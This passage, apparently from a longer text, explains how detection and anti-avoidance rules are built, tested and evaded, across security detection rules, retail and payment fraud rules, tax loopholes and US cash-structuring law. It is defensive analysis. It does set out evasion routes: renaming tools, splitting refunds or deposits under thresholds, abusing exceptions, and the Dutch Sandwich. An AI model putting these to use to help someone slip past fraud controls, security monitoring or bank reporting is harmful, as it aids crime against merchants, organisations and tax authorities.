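Unlike the Sigma rules, many public rules have no active maintainers. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million rules written in YARA, a language for describing patterns in malicious files, from 1,853 public repositories. Most were copies or near copies, leaving about 94,400 distinct rules. This count is approximate because it relies on a measure of textual similarity that sometimes groups unrelated rules or separates related ones.

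Half of the repositories had gone at least 782 days without an update. Repositories copied rules from one another a median of 4.2 years after the rules first appeared. Old rules may still work, so this delay doesn't mean that the typical rule was 4.2 years out of date. The larger problem is that a copy has no link to the original, so it keeps any fault that the rule's author later corrects.

A rule can also look well written and perform badly. The researchers examined 14,595 rules shared by at least three repositories. An automatic checker of the rules' form scored them 99.4 out of 100 on average. But when the researchers ran the rules on real files, one that looks for a common way of encoding text raised 1,337 false alarms on harmless software. It was also among the slowest rules, yet users had kept copying it.

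Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues advise users to get rules from their original repository and to assume that a public rule is outdated until they have checked it. The feeds that some security companies maintain show that delay is avoidable. In the study, the feed from one such company, ReversingLabs, had no lag.

### Retiring fraud rules

Better evidence supports removing whole rules, at least in fraud detection. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that looks for rules a merchant can switch off. Each rule accepts a payment, declines it or sends it to a person for review. If several rules match, the one with the highest priority applies.

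Judging each rule separately would give misleading results. Suppose two of the shop's rules each catch the same ten thefts. Both look useful, but the owner could drop either one without missing a theft, and would miss all ten by dropping both. Switching off a high-priority rule also lets the rules below it decide, and switching off a rule that adds customers to a blacklist affects every rule that checks the list. ARMS therefore evaluates whole sets of rules:

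1. It replays past transactions with some of the rules switched off.
2. It works out what the remaining rules would have decided, including any effects on the blacklist.
3. It compares these decisions with the frauds that customers or analysts later confirmed.
4. It tries other combinations and keeps the one that best meets the merchant's goals, such as fewer rules and alerts for nearly the same amount of fraud caught.

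The researchers tested ARMS on data from two online merchants, choosing the rules using earlier months and checking them on a later month. For the first merchant, ARMS switched off about half of 193 rules while keeping 95% of the original detection rate. For the second, it switched off about 80% of the rules and kept the false alarm rate low. Changing the priorities of the remaining rules brought no further gain for either merchant.

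These are large reductions in rule sets that specialists had tuned by hand for years. But at 95% of the original detection rate, one in twenty of the frauds caught before could get through, which may cost more than keeping the extra rules. The researchers also tested the smaller sets only on past transactions, not in production.

A replay can't show how fraudsters would respond to a rule change. Suppose thieves know that the shop checks refunds above 100, so they never ask for more. The rule catches nobody, so a replay without it shows no loss. But if the owner switched it off, thieves could start asking for 180. The owner could reduce this risk by switching off one rule at a time and watching whether the conduct it covered becomes more common.

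Rules that decline payments are also hard to evaluate, because nobody may ever learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. The first merchant had about 14 automatically declined payments for every confirmed fraud, so the researchers left these rules out of the optimization. A merchant could estimate how many declined payments are fraudulent by letting a small random sample through, but would have to bear the losses from any fraud.

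Other systems are designed to keep the rule set small from the start. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one called RIFF, which generates candidate rules from decision trees. It then adds rules one at a time, choosing the one that is most accurate on cases the selected rules don't cover, within a limit on false alarms.

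### When a silent security rule is dead

ARMS works because merchants eventually learn about many frauds. Security teams have far fewer confirmed attacks to learn from. The supercomputing centre had only 11 in about four years, so a replay would make nearly every rule look useless. According to Vermeer and colleagues, most network detection rules never raise an alert.

A rule that produces no alerts may be designed to detect a rare and serious attack, or it may be unable to fire, like the broken rules that Uetz and colleagues found in Sigma. The maintainer can check whether the organization still uses the software that the rule concerns, whether the log still contains the fields the rule needs, and whether the rule fires on a harmless imitation of the attack. The maintainer can delete the rule if the software has been permanently removed, but if only the log format has changed, the rule needs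 repair.

When two working rules overlap, the maintainer can use the procedure in *RuleGenie* (2025) to compare how much each rule covers, how much computing time it needs and how many false alarms it is likely to raise. Rules that share most of their alerts may still have different gaps, so an adversary who knows the gaps in one may be caught by the other. Before deleting either rule, the maintainer should look for target conduct that only that rule would catch, and run the same tests as after any other change.

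## Testing rules for gaps

Any edit to a rule can open a gap, even an edit made to close another gap. A test runs the rule on a chosen case and compares the result with what the author wanted. Simple tests take a few minutes and show little more than that the rule works at all. The strongest tests search a formal model of the rules for any case that gets through.

### Cases that must fire and cases that must not

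For the shop's refund rule, the author can start with one case that the till must flag, then change one property at a time.

| Product | Amount | Receipt | Loyalty member | Should the till flag it? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 180 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coat | 180 | No | No | No | No |
| Phone | 80 | No | No | No | No |
| Phone | 180 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Phone | 180 | No | Yes, purchase on file | No | No |
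| Headphones | 180 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Phone | 180 | No | Yes, joined today | Yes | No |

The second to fifth rows show that each condition has an effect. If the till had still raised a flag for the coat, the product condition would have no effect. The last two rows are failures, because the headphones raised a false alarm and the new member found a gap in the rule.

Every exception is worth testing with a case like the last one, in which the target conduct qualifies for the exception. For the loyalty exception, this test would have failed on the first day, before the evasion cost changed.

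Many working systems contain rules that would fail a must-fire test. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports on a study by the security vendor CardinalOps of more than 13,000 detection rules from hundreds of live systems. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire, for example because the log lacked a field that the rule needed. An article from the security training organization SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes (short codes that identify a file's contents), which those logs don't record.

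A test in the rule author's lab might not reveal this. A Sigma rule names only a general kind of log, such as "process creation", and other software maps that name to the actual records. *Detection Engineering* (2024), a page in the manual for the security investigation tool Velociraptor, attributes inaccuracies and compatibility problems to this loose definition. The must-fire case therefore has to run on the system that will use the rule.

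### Values on each side of a threshold

Testing refunds of 80 and 180 doesn't show exactly where the threshold is. If somebody types "at least 100" instead of "above 100", the mistake changes the result only for a refund of exactly 100. The author should therefore test 100, which must pass, and 101, which the till must flag.

Testing only these two values is not enough. Suppose the till compares amounts as text, so that "80" comes after "100" because 8 comes after 1. The till handles refunds of 100 and 101 correctly but wrongly flags a refund of 80. A test further from the threshold, such as 80, would reveal the mistake.

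A rule with two thresholds needs a test for each combination of meeting and missing them. The 2023 chip rule required a licence for chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. To test that clause, an official would need a chip that just meets both thresholds, one that just misses only the score, one that just misses only the density, and one that misses both.

None of these tests shows whether 100 was a sensible threshold or reveals that a customer can avoid it by splitting a refund. To find that gap, the author has to test a sequence, such as two refunds of 90 on the same phone, with a flag expected on the second. The till can't pass this test until somebody programs it to keep a record of earlier refunds.

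### Variants and past evasions

The next step is to take a case that the rule catches and change its form but not its effect. The five kinds of rewriting that Uetz and colleagues identified make a good checklist for rules that match text patterns. The tester then checks whether each variant still has the same effect, since otherwise it is not an evasion, and whether the rule fires.

Testing five changes to a command one at a time takes five tests. A rule may handle quotation marks and hyphens separately but miss a command that contains both, so it helps to test every pair as well, which adds ten tests. If each change is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and a program can test them all.

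Attacks can vary in how they run as well as in their text. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), from the security company's series on detection, explains why one test case is not enough by comparing tools that list the active sessions on a Windows computer. One is a script for PowerShell, Windows' command language. Another runs inside a program the attacker already controls, so it doesn't have to start a new process. A rule may pass a test with the script only because it detects the new PowerShell process, in which case it would miss the second tool.

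When someone finds an evasion, the maintainer can keep it as a must-fire case and rerun the whole collection after every edit. Suppose the shop added "handset" to its list of words last year. A new employee replaces the list with the till's product categories, but the old catalogue puts handsets under "accessories". Rerunning the cases reveals the reopened gap before any customer finds it. The must-not-fire cases have to be rerun too, because a rule that flagged every refund would pass every must-fire case.

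Programmers call this regression testing. It protects only against evasions that somebody has already noticed. It also tempts people to fix only the case that failed instead of the wider gap in the rule. Adding "handset" to the list makes the failed test pass, but the till still accepts "mobile". A second person could hold back a few variants from the rule's writer, which would give a fairer idea of how the rule handles new ones.

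### Counting distinct ways of doing the same thing

Organizations with thousands of rules usually summarize their protection by attack technique. Most use ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the US nonprofit MITRE. Rule writers label each rule with the techniques it addresses, and a chart shows a technique in green if at least one rule is labeled with it.

A rule's label describes what its writer had in mind. It doesn't show whether the rule works, and even as a description it is unreliable. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024) compared the labelled rules of three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) with those of Sigma, and found that products label the same threats inconsistently, so two companies' charts can differ even when their protection is the same.

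The charts can also make the rules look much better than they are. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a study of 14,652 detections. Of these, 47% needed fixing, and one in three of the relevant techniques had gaps.

MITRE's *Summiting the Pyramid* (September 2026) introduced a more informative measure, implementation coverage, which counts the distinct ways of performing a technique that a rule can detect. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who creates a scheduled task in Windows, which runs a program at a set time. The attacker could use PowerShell, edit the registry directly, type a command or load a task definition from a file. These count as separate implementations because each interacts with the system differently. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, the coverage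 is 2/8.

The calculation goes as follows.

1. A catalogue lists the implementations of each technique and the system interactions that each one requires. MITRE built it with a language model from ATT&CK's own examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small scripted attacks for testing defences.
2. A second table shows which log fields record each interaction.
3. A program reads a Sigma rule and works out which fields it uses.
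4. The program matches those fields to the implementations and reports the fraction. It also scores how hard the signals are for an attacker to avoid and how well they distinguish attacks from ordinary activity.

MITRE's case study *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applied this approach to 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is.

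Implementation coverage is a clear improvement on a green square, but its denominator includes only documented implementations. If the shop's owner lists three ways to turn a phone of unknown origin into cash (one refund, several part-refunds, and an exchange followed by a return), the refund rule detects one of three. If the owner never thought of the exchange, the same rule scores one of two.

The fraction also gives every implementation equal weight, whereas a deliberate evader only needs the easiest one that the rules miss. Raising coverage from 2/8 to 7/8 catches many attackers who weren't trying to avoid the rule, but if the remaining implementation was already the easiest, evasion is as easy as before. The program also compares fields instead of running attacks, so somebody still has to test whether the rule fires.

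### Deriving new rules from related techniques

A maintainer can use a list of missing implementations to decide what to work on next, but writing the rules takes time. Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work in *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity*. Their system, ARMS, is unrelated to Feedzai's system of the same name for retiring fraud rules.

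ARMS starts from one existing Sigma rule and the technique in its label. It looks for related techniques in three ways:

- techniques that belong to the same parent in ATT&CK;
- techniques with similar descriptions, according to a numerical measure of similarity in meaning;
- techniques that need the same conditions to work, such as the same privileges, and serve the same general purpose.

A language model then discards techniques that can't occur in the organization, such as attacks on Macs where every computer runs Windows. For each remaining technique, ARMS finds the closest scripted attack in Atomic Red Team. The language model receives the attack's command and one that triggers the original rule, then writes a new rule for the attack's command. Ordinary software checks the new rule's format.

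The researchers ran ARMS on 50 Sigma rules with three language models. For comparison, they gave the same task to GPT-4o without the rest of the system. A security practitioner and two language models judged whether each new rule kept the original purpose and fitted the new technique.

| System | Rules produced | Judged valid | Unchanged copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMS with Foundation-Sec | 173 | 166 (95.9%) | 0 |
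| ARMS with Lily | 179 | 159 (88.8%) | 0 |
| ARMS with GPT-4o mini | 168 | 154 (91.7%) | 0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 93 | 51 (54.8%) | 32 |

They also ran simulated attacks on a Windows 10 machine. For each version of ARMS, 49 to 55 rules applied to that setup, and at least 94.1% of those detected the attack. GPT-4o alone produced 15 applicable rules, of which 13 worked. According to the abstract, about 92% of the new rules detect the original behaviour, but that figure matches the share of rules judged valid across the three versions (479 of 520). The live test covered at most a third of the rules.

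The search for related techniques distinguishes ARMS from a plain language model. Without the search by parent technique, the version with GPT-4o mini produced 84 rules instead of 168. Without the filter for the organization's own systems, ARMS produced 232 rules, of which 163 (70.2%) were relevant. With the filter, it produced 168 rules, and 163 were again relevant, so the filter removed 64 rules with no apparent loss of relevant ones.

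I am less convinced that all of these rules close gaps in the original one. In one example, ARMS starts from a technique for listing user accounts and arrives at techniques for listing running programs and permission groups. An intruder may want all three, but a list of programs is no substitute for a list of accounts. Such a rule adds to the conduct the defender is trying to catch, which can be useful, but the original rule remains as easy to evade as before.

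The evaluation does not report false alarms either, and adding more than three new rules for every old one could produce many. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues recommend that engineers review uncertain rules at first. They limit ARMS to known techniques, and it can't produce a rule for a technique that has no matching attack in Atomic Red Team. A cautious maintainer could use Atomic Red Team's scripted attacks just to test the existing rules, and write a new rule only when an attack gets through.

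### Turning published exploits into hunting rules

When researchers discover a fault in a program, somebody often publishes a proof of concept, a short program that shows how to exploit it. Attackers can use this code, but defenders can also learn from it what an attack will look like. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, studied 45 vulnerabilities, mostly in web software. Public detection rules appeared for 37 of them. In 33 cases the proof of concept came first, by a median of 22 days.

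Their compiler, Encore, turns a proof of concept in the programming language Python into detection rules without running it. The main difficulty is that the code runs on the attacker's computer, while the defender has only the target's logs. Encore uses a table that lists what each library function does, and keeps only the effects that the target would record. It then produces three kinds of rule:

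- request rules match a visit to the vulnerable address;
- payload rules also require a distinctive piece of the attack's content;
- host rules match what the exploit does on the server, such as creating a file.

The researchers tested the rules on logs of attacks that used other people's code, so a rule could not succeed just by matching the code it was written from. Splunk had recorded the logs for 33 of the vulnerabilities, and the researchers recorded the other 12. They compared Encore with Splunk's own rules, with two simpler compilers, and with two language models that wrote rules from the same code.

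| Source of the rules | Exploits found, of 45 | Found with direct evidence | Alerts on another vulnerability's logs, of 1,964 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encore | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Splunk's analysts | 32 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Simpler compiler using CodeQL, a code analyser | 34 | 5 | 14 |
| Simpler compiler using the researchers' own extractor | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 7 | 31 |

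Encore's lead over Splunk comes from vulnerabilities for which Splunk had no specific rule or its rule didn't fire. Splunk had recorded 30 vulnerabilities for which it also had a specific rule. Its rules found all 30, and Encore's found 28. Encore's result is still strong, because Splunk had tested its rules on those logs, while Encore's were written without them. The language models wrote each set of rules once, without tools, so they might do better if they could test and revise their work.

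The difference between 43 and 12 matters more in practice. "Direct evidence" means a payload or host rule matched, and these rules raised no alerts on 27,081 harmless requests. The request rules, which account for the other 31 exploits, produced 9,113 leads from the same requests. Most of those requests deliberately used the vulnerable features, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. But a request rule can't distinguish an attack from normal use of the same page, so Shoaib and colleagues intend these rules for threat hunting, not alerts.

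They confirmed this with pairs of cases similar to those in the shop's first table, sending the requests for six exploits again with a harmless value in place of the attack. The payload rules fired on all six exploits and none of the harmless versions, while the request rules fired on both.

However, payload rules need logs that include the content of a request. Splunk's public web logs contain only the first line of each request, which has the address but not the content. Nine of the 12 exploits that Encore found with evidence were among the 12 vulnerabilities that the researchers had recorded themselves, in more detail.

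To test for evasion, the researchers adapted eleven kinds of change from earlier work, including the study by Uetz and colleagues. They applied each one to exploits of ten web vulnerabilities, which gave 110 variants. Encore's rules detected 105. Its payload rules, which should worry an attacker more, matched 72 of the 77 variants that carried a payload. Poirot, an older detection system, did equally well after someone broadened its search pattern by hand.

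These results are encouraging, but each change left the requested address and method unchanged, so the request rules had a stable feature to match. In another test, the researchers compiled rules from 64 alternative programs by other authors, covering eight of the vulnerabilities. Rules from 59 of these programs found the recorded attack, so Encore doesn't depend much on whose code it starts from.

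Encore needs a suitable proof of concept. Of the 14,933 public proofs of concept the researchers collected, 38.7% were in Python. Encore missed two exploits. One used a file transfer protocol that Encore's table did not cover adequately, and the published code for the other only sent a message.

### Letting a solver search for a gap

Tests with chosen cases can find gaps but can't show that there are none. Formal checking can show this, within limits. The tester translates the rules into logic, states the outcome that must never happen, and gives both to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The solver either returns a case that leads to that outcome or proves that none exists.

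Suppose the shop's till now identifies phones by barcode, so "handset" no longer works. The rule is

Flag = phone AND amount > 100 AND NOT receipt AND NOT member.

The owner wants to catch any large refund on a phone with no proof of purchase. Proof can be a receipt or an entry on the customer's account, so the forbidden outcome is an unflagged case of

Target = phone AND amount > 100 AND NOT receipt AND NOT on account.

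The solver looks for a case where Target is true and Flag is false.

1. Target requires a phone, an amount above 100 and no receipt, so the first three conditions of Flag are all true.
2. Flag can then be false only if the customer is a member.
3. Nothing in Target prevents that. The solver returns a case such as a phone, 101, no receipt, a member, and no purchase on the account.

The owner narrows the exception to members with that phone on their account:

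Flag = phone AND amount > 100 AND NOT receipt AND NOT (member AND on account).

For Flag to be false, the phone must now be on the account, but Target requires that it isn't. These requirements contradict each other, so no such case exists for any amount, including amounts that nobody tested.

The proof covers only what the formulas describe. They treat each refund separately, so two refunds of 90 don't count as Target and the solver doesn't report them. If the owner adds a second refund to the formulas and requires the total to stay at or below 100, the solver finds the split at once. The variable "phone" stands for a real phone, but the till identifies items by barcode. If a stolen phone carries a radio's barcode label, the till treats it as a radio, and the proof doesn't apply to that refund.

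A solver can also search for sequences of permitted steps, as in the earlier example of the exchanged coat. The tester describes the starting state and the available actions, then asks whether any sequence of up to, for example, five actions leads to cash for the phone. If the model includes exchanges, the solver finds the two-step route through the coat. If the tester leaves exchanges out, the solver may report that no route exists, even though any customer can still use the one through the coat.

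### Formal models of tax rules

Tax law suits such methods because much of it already consists of conditions and amounts. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The usual limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple. A couple who don't meet the full conditions add up their individual limits, and people who have to sell early, for example because of a new job, can get a reduced exemption.

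The section is ambiguous when only one spouse meets the conditions. It applies the reduction to one limit or the other, "whichever is applicable", but does not specify which one applies. In the test case, a man has lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell a year later because her workplace changes. The couple can exempt up to 500,000 dollars on one reading, and up to 375,000 on the other, which is his full 250,000 plus half of hers.

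The legal scholar Lawsky had already found this conflict. According to Yadamsuren and colleagues, she wrote both readings as formulas and used the solver Z3 to search for facts that gave different answers under each. She also used Catala, a programming language for statutes, which requires the writer to decide in advance which of two competing rules takes priority. A drafter who had to make that choice would have noticed the ambiguity.

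Yadamsuren and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the known conflict. GPT-4o found it with only one of three prompting strategies. Adding the rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, did not help. The model considered only 66% of the relevant rules with that prompt, compared with 100% when the prompt was in ordinary English. Results were reliable when the researchers used language models to help write a Prolog program and let the program do the reasoning. The program gave the same answer every time and correctly identified cases where the two readings differed.

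That is a useful division of labour, but the paper goes too far in saying the program identifies inconsistencies autonomously. The researchers knew about the conflict and put both readings into the program. It could find the affected taxpayers, but if they had translated only one reading of "whichever is applicable", it could not have detected the other. An IRS regulation has also resolved the conflict in practice by having couples add up their separate limits.

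Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, searched for whole avoidance plans. Their model records where each company in a group is based, where its managers are, who owns it, and who owns or rents a patent. The possible actions are creating a subsidiary, licensing the patent, and transferring it. Each action and tax reduction is linked to the law that allows it. A program starts with one American company, tries many sequences of actions, and calculates the after-tax profit from each.

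The researchers could search for gaps without defining a forbidden outcome. They compared plans in which the group did business in all four countries that had customers: the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. These plans earned the same revenue, so their profits after tax should have been nearly equal. But when the researchers ranked the plans by profit, they found several sharp steps, which suggested that the more profitable plans benefited from some legal advantage. They then checked which laws appeared unusually often in the plans above each step.

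The most profitable group of plans relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law about dealings with low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. Both are part of the "Dutch Sandwich", a well-known scheme that multinational companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The program had no instructions for that scheme, but the researchers had chosen the countries and laws with it in mind. The method can therefore pick out a loophole from a small set of relevant laws. Finding an unknown one in a full tax code would be much harder, partly because somebody would first have to translate the code.

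Language models did not translate reliably in this study. The researchers asked several to convert short English descriptions into the study's notation. One described an American company that owned a patent, and another listed three conditions for a tax deduction. Accuracy varied between models and settings, and some settings produced no correct answers. Yadamsuren and colleagues also cite earlier work in which automated extraction missed dates and amounts of money. Newer models are probably better, but translation errors are particularly harmful here because the solver then proves something about the wrong rule. People can catch some of these errors by running the translated rules on cases with known answers.

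Even with a perfect translation of the chosen laws, the program can't find a scheme that requires an action missing from the model. In the study by Fratrič and colleagues, for example, companies can't lend each other money, so the program would never find a scheme that moved profits abroad as interest on a loan, however long it searched.

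## Writing rules that are costly to evade

How hard a rule is to evade depends largely on which properties its conditions test. In the shop, conditions on the word "handset" or loyalty scheme membership are easy to evade because the customer can choose both, but the customer can't choose the phone's serial number. Suppose the shop records the serial number of every phone it sells, and clerks scan any phone a customer hands in. The till then flags anyone who would receive more than 100, in cash or goods, for a phone the shop never sold. The typed name no longer matters, the loyalty exception is unnecessary, and swapping the phone for a coat raises the flag at the exchange. Only the two part-refunds of 90 still get through.

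The new rule tests for something the target conduct can't do without, whereas the old one tested things the adversary could freely choose.

### Five levels of robustness

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, turned this principle into Summiting the Pyramid, a method for scoring detection rules. The method is named after the Pyramid of Pain, David Bianco's diagram that ranks clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The Center's *Definitions* describes robustness as the effort an adversary needs to evade a rule, which is close to the evasion cost used here. The shop examples in the table are invented.

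| Level | What the rule tests | What evasion takes | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values that anyone can change, such as a filename or network address | Changing the value | The word "phone" |
| 2 | Features of a tool the attacker brings | Modifying the tool | A misprint on one gang's forged receipts |
| 3 | Features of a tool that was already there | Finding another tool, since this one is hard to modify | The entry the till makes for every exchange |
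| 4 | Features of some ways of performing the technique | Using a substantially different way | Cash paid for a phone the shop never sold |
| 5 | Features of every way of performing it | Switching to a different technique | Anything of value given for a phone the shop never sold |

A customer can evade the level 4 condition by taking vouchers instead of cash. This doesn't work at level 5, where the customer has to give up on this shop or try another kind of fraud.

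A score also has a letter for the log record's source: A for application libraries, U for the operating system's user mode, and K for its core, the kernel. Attackers can sometimes bypass the outer layers by calling deeper functions directly, so kernel records are the hardest to avoid. The method assumes that the attacker hasn't tampered with the log.

The levels come from reasoning about what an attacker controls, not from measured hours or prices. They rank rules, but the gap between levels 1 and 2 may be much larger or smaller than the gap between levels 2 and 3.

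### Scoring a rule for AdFind

Administrators and intruders both use AdFind, a program that looks up the users and computers in a company's network. One Sigma rule fires when a program's filename matches AdFind's and the command contains one of five words that AdFind uses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense scores the rule as follows:

1. The rule reads a record that Windows monitoring software makes in user mode when a program starts, so the letter is U.
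2. An attacker can rename the file, so the filename condition is at level 1.
3. The five words are built into AdFind, and avoiding them means changing its source code. That condition is at level 2.
4. AND takes the lower of the two levels, so the rule scores 1U.

Renaming the file is enough to evade the rule, however hard the five words are to change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* therefore gives conditions joined by AND the lowest of their ranks, and conditions joined by OR the highest. Evasion costs combine the same way, except that they can add up under OR, unlike ranks. As an exception, two level 4 conditions joined by OR rise to level 5 if together they cover every way of performing the technique.

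To improve the rule, the centre replaces the filename with the original name stored inside the program, which stays the same when the file is renamed. An attacker would have to edit or rebuild the program to change that name, so both conditions are now at level 2 and the rule scores 2U. Deleting the filename condition would also have raised the score to 2U, because removing a condition from an AND never makes evasion easier. But the rule would then flag any program whose command contained one of the five words.

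The published replacement still looks for a backslash before the name, left over from the field that held the full file path. The new field normally holds only the name, so the rule as printed would probably never fire. The robustness score doesn't reflect this fault. The score is only meaningful if the rule works, which only a must-fire test can confirm.

Exceptions also get a level, based on how hard they are to abuse. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time* scores a rule that detects Cobalt Strike, an attack tool. The rule looks for the names of certain channels that programs use to exchange data, and exempts some names that Windows uses. The exception is at level 3, but attackers can easily change the names the rule looks for, so the whole rule scores only 1K. Tightening the exception first would therefore gain nothing.

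In an exception, joining conditions with AND can make the rule harder to evade. An attacker has to satisfy both conditions, so the exception is as hard to abuse as the harder condition is to satisfy. This is why narrowing the shop's loyalty exception to members with that phone on their account helped.

### Unavoidable features in innocent activity

Rules that are easy to evade are usually precise. A rule that looks for the fingerprint of one malicious file raises almost no false alarms, though changing a single byte of the file defeats it. Rules that are harder to evade look for features that attackers can't avoid, but everybody else may use those features too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Level 3* notes that attacks with an organization's own tools are much harder to tell apart from normal work. Since attacks are rare, most alerts will be false even if the feature appears in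 only a small share of harmless events.

The shop's new rule has this problem on a small scale. When a manufacturer replaces a faulty phone under guarantee, the replacement has a serial number that isn't in the shop's records, so returning it raises a false alarm.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Detection Decomposition Diagram (D3)* shows the trade-off for LSASS, a Windows process that holds sign-in secrets. Intruders must access the process to get the secrets, but harmless programs access it too. Limiting the rule to kinds of access associated with known attacks makes the alerts more targeted. The resulting rule is at level 4, because an intruder who can get the secrets with another kind of access would evade it.

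MITRE recommends that rule authors first find the sets of features that appear however an attacker performs a technique, then choose among them, putting resistance to evasion before accuracy. They add exceptions last, and only on fields that an adversary would find hard to change. This order makes sense because exceptions can remove false alarms from a broad rule but cannot make it catch what its main conditions miss. It requires more work at the start, since somebody has to research every known way of performing the technique.

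Sometimes no feature of the act separates the guilty from the innocent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques* (2025) suggests looking at three kinds of context: details of the act, the acts before and after it, and the circumstances around it. In the shop example, a cash refund on a coat looks innocent without the record of the earlier exchange. The Center describes the aim as inferring motive from security logs, which a rule can do only indirectly, although law can make motive itself a condition.

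### A purpose clause behind a precise rule

A purpose clause forbids acting in order to avoid another rule, whatever form the act takes. Whether a precise rule applies depends only on the final case x', while whether a purpose clause applies depends on why somebody moved from x to x'. The clause therefore covers new tricks without an amendment. An evader can then escape it only by hiding the purpose, so its strength depends on the available evidence of intent.

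US law on cash uses both kinds of rule. Banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars to the government, and the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" such a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, structuring can involve cash transactions of any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions, by a person acting alone or with others. Splitting a large sum is only one example, and no deposit has to exceed 10,000 dollars.

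This definition depends almost entirely on the word "purpose". FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from the Treasury's financial crime bureau, explains that a bank doesn't add up deposits made on different business days for its cash reports, but that those deposits can still be structuring. But FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from the manual for US bank examiners, warns that a bank should not assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. It should look at the account's history and the customer's circumstances.

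### Ratzlaf and the response of Congress

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000. He brought $100,000 in cash to the casino and learned that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought eight cashier's cheques for $9,500 each. He used them to pay $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two cheques but cancelled when they heard that this would require a report.

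Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known this was illegal. The court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied to people "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that this required knowing that structuring was a crime.

The majority also denied that structuring is obviously wrong. A shopkeeper might deposit 9,500 dollars twice a week because a single larger deposit could lead to a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The court recalled its own example from 1873, when cheques of 20 dollars or more carried a two-cent duty. Someone who paid a 20-dollar debt with two 10-dollar cheques avoided the duty lawfully. The majority said that criminal law should give fair warning and that doubts about its meaning should favour the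 defendant.

The four dissenters replied that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions and is trying to keep information from the government. They thought this was enough warning. Their argument is stronger for Ratzlaf, because a casino official had told him about the reports, than for a shopkeeper who has only a vague idea that large deposits cause trouble.

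According to *Structuring*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the government had to drop many pending cases because investigators had no evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the "willfully" requirement for structuring in September 1994. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but not that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

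A chance remark can help prove the purpose behind a suspicious pattern of deposits. FinCEN's *State Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring to Avoid BSA Reporting Requirements* describes a man who opened accounts at several banks within two and a half weeks and deposited more than 540,000 dollars in 100-dollar notes. Each deposit was between 9,000 and 9,900 dollars, so he made at least 55. He claimed in court that he had never heard of the reporting rules. But while a teller was filling in a report, he had said he thought it was only for amounts over 10,000 dollars, and his later deposits were all below that. A jury convicted him on nearly 60 charges under a state law with a similar purpose clause.

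### General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

The ban on structuring protects a small group of reporting and record-keeping rules. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule that protects a large part of their tax law in the same way. Governments often want people to reduce their tax, for example by paying into a pension, so such a rule can't forbid everything done to reduce tax and needs a further test to separate intended savings from abuse.

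Since 2013, the United Kingdom's rule has covered tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule. In the United States, courts developed a test of "economic substance", which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the test applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The fund with two opposite bets that o1-preview devised would be an obvious target.

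The consequences also differ from those for structuring. A general anti-avoidance rule normally cancels the tax benefit and sometimes adds a penalty, but doesn't by itself make the taxpayer a criminal. The authority can therefore act on weaker evidence of purpose than a criminal court would need, and a mistaken decision does less damage. But if the worst outcome is paying the tax that was due anyway, an aggressive taxpayer may still think avoidance is worth trying.

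### Precise rules and open standards

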